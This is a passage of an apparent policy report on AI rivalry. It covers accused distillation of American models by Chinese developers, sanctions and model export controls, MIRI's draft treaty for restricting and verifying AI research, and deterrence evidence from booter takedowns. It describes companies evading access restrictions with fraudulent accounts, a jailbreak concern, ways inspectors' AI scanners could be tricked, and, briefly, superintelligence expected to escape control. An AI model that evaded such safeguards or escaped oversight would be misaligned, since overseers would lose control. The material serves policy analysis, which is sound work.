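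The three companies' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, according to The News' *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). At the same average length, that would be 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 data. A small amount of well-chosen material can still be valuable, but these numbers do not show that DeepSeek owed its success to Claude.

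CNAS's stronger argument is that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much effort on distillation if it were useless. This makes it likely that distillation helps them, but not that they would fail without it.

### The accusations and the replies

Three American companies described large-scale distillation in February 2026. OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of bypassing its access restrictions, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming those responsible. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures and published much larger ones in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists these by company.

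| Disclosure by Anthropic | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | About 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, from April to June |
| September | Alibaba | More than 151 million, from May to July |
| September | Moonshot | More than 23 million, from May to July |
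| September | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| September | Z.ai | More than 3.4 million, in June and July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them could count some activity twice. The growth since February may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and holds the records that would confirm its claims, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

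The FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in an advisory on 8 September that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies have their own sources of intelligence, but they may also have relied on what American companies told them.

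Kratsios had already accused Moonshot in July of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis, accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, as The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports. Moonshot's reply and the accusation could both be partly true, since a company can improve its model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers.

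### Defences and sanctions against distillation

Technical defences seem to have made distillation harder. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up when the defences proved hard to beat, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Reuters' sources said that as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's. Both developers moved to easier targets, but this still set them back, because switching takes time and a developer can learn less from an older model.

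One company's defences therefore protect the others only if every company improves its own. CNAS wants American developers and cloud companies to share warning signs with one another, and asks the government to confirm that this would not break competition or privacy law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing some information by April 2026.

A Just Security article argues that such defences cannot change the incentive to distil, because a company that succeeds gains a great deal and faces an expected penalty (qF, in the terms used earlier) close to zero. The article predates the reports of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, which suggest that defences can be effective without punishing anyone. Still, neither company appears to have stopped trying, so the defences have worked as cost imposition and partial denial.

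The American government has promised to add penalties. On 23 April 2026 the White House issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), in which it found that organisations, mainly Chinese ones, were distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns". The White House promised to share information with American companies, help them defend themselves and hold the foreign companies accountable.

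A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the State Department identify offenders and publish their names. Officials would then have to decide whether to put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members cannot receive American technology without a licence. It would also authorise sanctions freezing offenders' assets.

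Congress had apparently not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the government's standards institute write guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

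CNAS and Just Security both recommend sanctions that escalate in steps, but they start with different targets. CNAS wants the US government to first blacklist and sanction the foreign intermediaries that sell access to American models, and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. If the distillation continued, the government would freeze the developers' assets. CNAS also wants American diplomats to tell Beijing and the developers in advance which conduct would trigger each step.

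Just Security proposes that the US government first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The government would then stop American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and sanction individuals involved in the campaigns. It would wait until after these steps to freeze the companies' assets and threaten foreign firms that continued to help them. At each step it would tell the companies how they could get the pressure reduced, because the aim is to change their behaviour.

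Z.ai's case offers some evidence about the first of these measures. The United States put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military, and it has since become one of the leading developers of open-weight models. If Anthropic's figures are right, it was also distilling Claude on a large scale eighteen months after the listing. The listing may have slowed the company, but did not deter it. One reason is that the list restricts goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department does not currently count answering a customer's questions through an AI service as any of these.

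Z.ai may also have had little left to lose. Miller found that threatening sanctions over nuclear weapons programs worked best on states that depended on the United States. By the same logic, Moonshot, which rents American chips, is easier to deter than a company that the United States has already blacklisted. If the United States cut Moonshot off from those chips before it misbehaved again, it could no longer deter Moonshot by threatening to do so.

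Any sanctions would require identifying who is responsible, which can be difficult. Requests often reach an American model through intermediaries that mix many customers' traffic, so the model's owner may not know who sent them. CNAS nonetheless thinks developers have identified several Chinese companies with high confidence. The government would also have to convince other countries, but the best evidence may come from secret intelligence or from companies that want to hurt a competitor.

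Wrongdoing is also hard to prove because distillation is a standard technique, and whether it is legitimate depends largely on how someone obtained access. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026) writes that experts object to the House bill's reliance on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite at any time. The experts would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and require the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names.

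American developers can also be accused of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission. Just Security responds that the Chinese campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts and could strengthen China's military, whereas copyright owners can sue American companies. This distinction is reasonable for American policy, but it will not persuade governments that consider both practices theft or consider neither to be theft.

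China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals needed for electronics and weapons. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, and Just Security acknowledges that the United States has little protection against a long interruption. Each step in a sanctions plan therefore has to harm China's developers more than the retaliation harms the United States, or at least matter more to Beijing than retaliating does.

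Stout would leave most of the work of preventing distillation to the companies that sell access to AI models. These companies can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can, and he worries that government protection would weaken their incentive to improve their own security. The delays reported in November support his view that company defences are valuable. Sanctions could still help, because penalties for intermediaries could make those defences harder to evade.

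### Costs to the side that imposes the controls

Ekman's test for cost imposition is whether the side imposing the costs suffers less than its rival. China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could reduce that revenue by another $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips. If she is right, the controls cost Nvidia little while demand exceeds supply, though they might cost it much more in a slump. Either way, they encourage Chinese customers to help build up Nvidia's future competitors.

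Controls on access to models can hurt the controlling side much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department worried that adversaries might exploit a possible jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended both models for everyone.

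According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the ban on Fable 5 was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. They point out that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories, so a ban on foreigners also shuts out many of the people who build the models. The government had reversed the ban by early July, but customers abroad had learned that they could lose a service overnight.

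Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it and run it without depending on a foreign government's permission. Graylin and Rosenwasser link this and several other announcements to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order is a more plausible explanation for the advertising than for the model itself. RUSI expects the order to strengthen Europe's existing efforts to develop independent AI and to encourage poorer countries to use open-weight models, even though these models lag behind the frontier.

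Losing a service for a few weeks does little harm to a determined actor, which may already have other models or copies of what it needs. Most of the harm fell on ordinary customers and on allies, who had been content to buy AI from American companies. An order that makes lawful access unreliable also reduces the value of staying out (W in the earlier inequality) for countries that did not want to compete.

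## Proposals to restrict AI research and how far they could be enforced

Under chip controls, a developer can still look for methods that need fewer chips, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.4. Some researchers therefore want governments to restrict AI research as well as hardware. No government has banned such research, so the evidence on these proposals comes mostly from design studies, in which researchers write out a scheme in detail and look for conflicting rules and easy workarounds. These studies can't establish whether governments would sign the scheme or whether scientists would obey it.

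The most detailed design is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at once, but they admit that the political will did not exist. They cite many arms control precedents as evidence that such rules are feasible, but not as evidence that they would work for AI.

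### MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition, and would press and pay other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft limits training by the number of FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual calculations that chips perform, added up over a whole training run.

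| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any permitted training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Smaller training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Capacity above 16 H100s | Owners must move it to a declared site and accept monitoring |

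The ban starts slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but that is hard to predict, so they limit compute instead and set the figure cautiously. The lower limit for existing models addresses those whose weights are already public. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but they might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

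Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Countries would have 120 days to move clusters larger than this to declared sites. Inspectors there would check that the chips run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. People could keep using current AI services, and factories could keep making chips.

The research rules would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this work would continue under monitoring and the rest would be illegal. It would also be illegal to fund, teach or publish the banned work, or to help anyone abroad do it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

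If a state broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, but it would have to publish its target and its conditions for stopping. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles MAIM, but with an agreed red line drawn much earlier, as Abecassis recommended when he criticised MAIM.

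The voting rules weaken the design because a council, initially just the United States and China, must agree unanimously before inspectors can search a suspected undeclared site. Either country could therefore block a search of its own territory, which is where the other would most fear a secret project. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, let a 15-member council order a search by majority vote. The United States and China would probably find the newer version easier to sign, but each would have to rely on its own spies to detect a secret project by the other and on its own threats to stop it.

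### Why the draft restricts research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would fail if research continued. They assume that progress continues at its historical rate of threefold a year, which would shrink the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. If progress is tenfold a year, which seems a safer figure for planning, the limit would fall below two chips in the first year.

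Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 H100s about two years even at full speed, so a small unmonitored cluster is almost useless for a run that size. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

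Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, about two years' worth of progress at the historical rate. If compute needs fell steadily, inspectors would have time to lower the limits, but a jump might come without warning. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start, so the draft lets the coalition extend the research ban beyond current methods.

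### How much compute new methods need

A limit on chips might by itself slow research if researchers needed many chips to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea. Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, listed 36 innovations used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

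For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper's experiments, and recorded the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

A cap of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips, which by Barnett's figures together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, in many cases because they made an existing calculation run faster and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, used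 the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The draft agreement would not monitor clusters twice as large as Barnett's eight-chip cap, so at least half of the innovations could have come from hardware that no inspector would visit. Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster in the world with fewer than eight H100s.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of compute, and later tests of whether an idea worked in larger models. It also covers only pre-training methods that were used in two open models. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably waste less chip time. Barnett thinks they might even turn to methods that suit small projects, which would work against the purpose of a cap.

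Among innovations that required a substantial number of operations, the number used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Small hidden clusters would then be much less useful, but the trend reflects how much compute well-supplied laboratories chose to use, which may be far more than they needed.

Barnett also counts minor and major improvements equally. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that this matters, since most of the individual changes tested cut compute needs by less than half. Together, the improvements reduced compute needs 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects. A hidden laboratory that collected small improvements would therefore gain less than it expected. It might still find something as important as the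 transformer, but could have trouble recognising it, because the transformer's advantage over older networks was much smaller at small scale.

Scher cites two senior Google researchers who say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A hidden laboratory would therefore want to test its best ideas on a large cluster. Under the draft, the owner of a monitored cluster would have to submit the training code, and inspectors would reject any method not on the approved list. The laboratory would need a large secret data centre, or would have to risk using methods it had not tested at scale. Chip monitoring and the research ban support each other because the monitoring keeps ideas from being developed into dangerous models, while the ban reduces the number of ideas that might make a small cluster sufficient.

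### Finding people who break the ban

Verifying the ban is much harder than drafting it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from the August before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called verification one of the plan's weak points and described the list of possible methods as a "kitchen sink approach". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms and considers three types of violator: a covert state project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups who may have ideological motives.

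Eight of the mechanisms are for hidden projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, and five are for checking what monitored chips are doing. The other three are meant to keep models and knowledge from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms informally by cost and benefit, and acknowledges that some need years of development and others may prove undesirable.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against hidden projects. America's securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards and asylum for informants and their families. Scher and colleagues note that governments may see such payments as bribing citizens to betray their country.

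Intelligence agencies would have less to look for than they do with nuclear weapons, because the only conspicuous inputs to AI research are data centres and chips, and the research needs relatively few chips. International inspectors could search suspicious sites, but the precedent is discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a search at short notice that another member cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

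Declared companies are easier to check. Scher favours having an AI program read a company's code and research documents and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see the company's commercial secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the program had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Governments could also station inspectors inside companies, as the United States has done at its nuclear power stations since 1978.

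The small number of experts makes restrictions on AI research more feasible. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six leading developers' model papers and announcements. Allowing for other companies, they estimate that the top firms have about 5,000 researchers. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. Wider definitions give much larger numbers, including about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences and around a million employees of the relevant chip companies. In his later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

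A government could regularly interview a few thousand people and keep track of where they work. Monitoring tens of thousands would be a large undertaking, though intelligence agencies could concentrate on those with the rarest skills. But someone who invents a new approach to AI may not be among the people being monitored.

### Whom the penalties would reach

The draft requires penalties severe enough to deter but lets each country choose them. Scher thinks they could include prison. He expects criminalisation to cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. Studies of ordinary crime suggest that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

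If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, researchers would need ten years to achieve what they now achieve in one. At tenfold annual progress, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip in about 14 months. With a tenth of the effort, it would not have to fall that far for 12 years. Progress would probably slow by less than this, because today's laboratories duplicate much of one another's work.

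The risk also depends on who the remaining researchers are and whether they work together. If 10 percent of 5,000 researchers remained, there would be 500, more than the 470 contributors OpenAI named when it announced GPT-5 and far more than the 199 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper. They might achieve little if they were scattered among universities and basements, but they could form a full frontier team if one government gathered them in a secret laboratory. Even if only 1 percent remained, 50 very good researchers with enough chips might be dangerous.

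The penalties would affect the three types of violator very differently:

| Violator | Effect of criminal penalties | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | Strong: its staff, offices and investors are known and within reach of the courts | It disguises banned work as permitted work, or its government protects it |
| Academics and small groups | Considerable for those who want careers, funding and publications; weak for committed believers | They work on clusters too small to detect |
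| Covert state project | Very little at home, because the state that should prosecute is the employer | It has money, security and perhaps a secret data centre |

A scientist in a covert state project may face more danger from refusing to work than from breaking an international rule. Other countries could arrest him if he travelled, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The risk of arrest might worry someone who hopes to live abroad, but it would hardly affect someone whose government will never let him leave. The coalition would have to use sanctions, sabotage or force against the government itself, and these are the threats that are least convincing against a great power.

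Smaller states outside the agreement could also recruit researchers who had lost their jobs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that even a few of them could make a large difference to a foreign programme. It recommends arresting people who move abroad to continue banned work, and paying former AI developers to do safer research. A centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work for the same reason. Generous salaries would make AI researchers more expensive for a rogue state to hire, even if nobody detected its programme.

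The team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage in compute. That is plausible if the coalition controls the chips and little research leaks out. Barnett's results give some reason to doubt it, because the state might need only a small cluster to discover better methods, even if it needed a large one to use them.

### Secrecy as an alternative

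Governments could instead let research continue and keep the results secret. The nearest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine in America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone, and it stays secret unless officials release it. Other information usually becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

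The doctrine may be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A district court sided with the government, which dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court has settled whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. The case also shows that a court order can do little to protect a secret once several people know it.

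Cryptography is a closer comparison with AI because its products are also software and mathematics. The United States regulated cryptography exports as weapons until 1996. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and an appeals court accepted that computer code can be protected speech, but that judgment was later withdrawn, so the law is still unclear. The controls did not stop strong cryptography from spreading around the world, and AI methods would be similarly hard to contain because they too are short, useful and easy to copy.

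Scher expects secrecy to delay hidden projects at first, but not to keep assuring others that those projects have stopped advancing. Many algorithmic secrets are small enough for an engineer to remember. Outsiders also make their own discoveries, and he estimates that the open-source community's knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

Unlike a research ban, secrecy lets the leader continue and slows only the followers. It is suitable for keeping a dangerous model from terrorists, but it does not stop a reckless leader. Between rivals, it may make matters worse, because a government hiding legitimate AI research looks much like one hiding a bid for superintelligence. The draft therefore requires members to report certain research to the coalition while forbidding them to publish it.

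### If AI systems do the research

Much of the case for enforcement depends on experts being scarce, and automation could end that scarcity. In 2026 Scher wrote that by the time any agreement took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. A secret project that once needed several hundred specialists might then need only a few administrators and a data centre.

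This would weaken several of his best mechanisms at once. A project with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. Interviews and employment records reveal nothing about software, and the threat of losing a career or going to prison does not deter it. Copying an AI researcher takes minutes rather than the years needed to train a human one. If small models became good enough, they could do the research on unmonitored consumer hardware.

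Automation would also undermine the draft's assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, which is its reason for allowing people to keep running existing models. If permitted models can do such research, inspectors must know what each model is being used for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher suggests that AI programs could check users' requests and models' answers for banned research. But this would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

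An alternative is to act before such models exist or spread. Scher's example is a rule limiting computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data, combined with tests of the model's research ability. He admits that testers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A rule for new models also wouldn't stop the use of any capable research model whose weights were already public, and open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by only a few months.

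Two considerations make enforcement look more feasible. Monitoring an AI system's work raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person's, so governments could supervise automated research at declared sites more closely than they could supervise human scientists. Hidden AI researchers would also still need chips for experiments, though specialists disagree about how much a shortage of compute would limit them. If it limits them severely, a thousand AI researchers sharing eight H100s would spend most of their time waiting. Otherwise, enforcement would depend almost entirely on finding secret data centres, which Scher already considers the most difficult part.

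### Repression, scientific freedom and lost benefits

One objection Scher and colleagues raise to their own plan is that it could help authoritarian governments by giving them central control of AI chips, access to private training data and a reason to keep researchers under surveillance. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards.

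This comparison works only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its owners, but Scher and colleagues expect it to escape control. The surveillance, however, would begin immediately. A government that already imprisons its critics could accuse a troublesome scientist of banned research, and foreign inspectors might be unable to check the charge without seeing the research. In a later paper, Scher accepts that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression. He regards whistleblower channels as low-risk but thinks other mechanisms would need extremely careful design. Scanning people's conversations with AI systems would surely need such care, even if software did the reading and passed on only what looked suspicious.

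Scher and colleagues agree that restricting scientific research is usually a bad idea, but they hope the ban can be narrow and have negligible effects outside AI. The boundary is hard to draw, because a method invented to help a model read medical scans may also improve a general-purpose model. Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict where research will lead. The head of the coalition's technical body could also widen the ban immediately for up to 30 days if delay would pose a security risk, so a legal project could become illegal overnight.

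Governments and scientists have used milder measures before. In 2014 the United States stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but did not outlaw the experiments. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary limits to genetic engineering. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want lawful and respectable jobs. Such steps would do less damage to free inquiry, but they would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research and keep it private.

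The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that its plan would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Members could keep today's models, though, and the coalition could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The coalition would also give members access to its computing clusters for socially useful work and deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. These measures would raise the value of restraint, W in the earlier inequality, as well as the cost of defiance.

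Far more money is at stake than in most earlier bans. In his talk, Scher compared the roughly $10 billion market for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out in 1987, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Because this compares a market's sales with a company's value, the true ratio is smaller than 400 to one, but industry would still strongly oppose restrictions.

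Scher and colleagues think these losses are worth accepting because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is much smaller, or who expects a covert state project to defeat the ban anyway, could reasonably disagree. Patients who might have benefited from better AI would bear some of the losses in either case, and they would lose much more under a ban lasting decades than under one lasting five years. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

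## Studies of deterring criminals and terrorists

Unlike a state that breaks a research ban, a terrorist cell or a gang of hackers may have no data centres to lose and no trade that other countries can cut off. Whether such groups can be deterred depends on how individuals respond to the risk of arrest and how small groups respond to the risk of failure. Most of the evidence comes from criminology, because ordinary crimes happen often enough to study statistically.

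### Being caught and being punished

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin restates the conclusions of his 2013 review. Since the eighteenth century, reformers have argued that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Nagin narrows this claim to the certainty of being caught. An offender goes to prison only if he is caught, charged, convicted and sentenced to prison, and nearly all the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns the chance of being caught.

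He discards much of the older research. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared crime and punishment across American states, but crime rates and sentencing can each affect the other. These studies also couldn't separate the effect of fearing prison from the effect of locking offenders up.

Nagin puts more trust in five later studies of the threat of prison. In a randomised trial, David Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that people in California who faced 25 years or more in prison for their next serious crime had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who did not. The other three studies found no convincing effect. In one, Randi Hjalmarsson found no clear change in the crimes young men reported committing when they became legal adults,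 even though they thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points.

Policing has more consistent effects. In Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, changed less. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt. He finds little evidence that faster responses or better investigations deter crime.

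*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of the 2013 review, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But the fines experiment worked because jail was both likely and unpleasant, and a trivial penalty would probably deter nobody even if it were certain.

In the earlier inequality, doubling the chance of a penalty (q) has the same effect as doubling its size (F). Nagin offers one reason this may be wrong in practice. Someone who is arrested can lose his job, friends and reputation whatever the court decides. Suppose the legal penalty is worth 10, these other losses are worth 40, and the chance of arrest is 10 percent. The expected cost is 5. Doubling the legal penalty raises it only to 6, but doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 10.

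The deterrent advantage of detection over heavier sentences shrinks for a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, or whose friends would admire him for it. Detection is still worth more, because police who discover a plot can stop it, whereas a sentence comes too late to do so. Criminal bans on AI research also depend on detection. Scher cites Nagin's review in support of them, but a group whose cluster is too small to detect would have very little chance of receiving the penalty, however severe.

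### Police action against attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, starting at a few dollars a month. Police believe many customers are minors, and a common use is to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Booters are a useful comparison for AI because they give unskilled people an ability they could not have developed themselves.

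*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used an interrupted time-series design. The researchers modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the long-term trend and the time of year, and measured how far the number fell below the model's prediction after each police action. The main counts came from decoy machines that attackers tried to use. The researchers checked these counts against running totals that booters published to attract customers.

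*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger operation by American, British and Dutch police. Some of the researchers had helped to monitor and rank the targets. In December 2022 the police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses. The researchers used three sets of attack records, with 4.6 million, 9.8 million and 32.9 million entries, and the published totals of 207 booters.

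| Event | Fall in recorded attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30 percent | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man involved in the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24 percent | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21 percent | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40 percent | 8 weeks |
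| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32 percent | 10 weeks |
| First wave of the later operation, December 2022 | 20 to 40 percent | About 6 weeks |
| Second wave, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

The largest single fall in attacks followed a court case, but Collier and colleagues do not conclude that sentencing works, because the effect varied greatly between countries and other events were disrupting the market at the time. They are more confident in the broad closures, which made it harder for customers to find a working booter. Police action could also provoke retaliation. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled.

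The later operation's effect was also short-lived. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. The first-wave booters that returned got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found other suppliers. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues treat the 20 to 40 percent fall in attacks as an upper limit on the operation's effect, since attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

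The second wave probably had less effect because the first had already driven out the less committed sellers. Nine of the second wave's 11 targets had returned after being seized in the first. Nuclear sanctions show the same selection effect.

Britain's National Crime Agency also tried a much cheaper approach, which Vu and colleagues estimate cost only a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the advertisements ended.

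One campaign in one country is limited evidence. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven European campaigns from 2021 and 2022 by comparing changes in attacks where they ran with changes elsewhere. Vu and colleagues describe the results as mixed and short-term.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the British advertisements deterred people by changing their calculation of risk. Many users believed that booters were more or less legal, and the advertisements corrected that belief, which seems to have kept newcomers out. A determined actor already knows that an attack is illegal. Booter customers were also more careless than a serious plotter would be, since only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public services that hide a user's location.

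In the later operation, British police also set up fake booters, which attracted about 7,000 visits in two months. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes the larger purpose as making customers suspect that the next booter they joined might belong to the police. A similar tactic could damage trust in criminals who sell access to AI services. It would do little against a well-known open-weight model, because people can download it from its developer.

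Customers of a booter, which sells DDoS attacks as a service, depend on its operator to keep it running. Someone who has downloaded an AI model no longer needs the supplier, so closing the website that hosted it would only stop new downloads. The standard for success also differs, because Vu and colleagues would count it as a policy win if only skilled individuals could still launch DDoS attacks, whereas those individuals are the main danger when a weapon could kill thousands.

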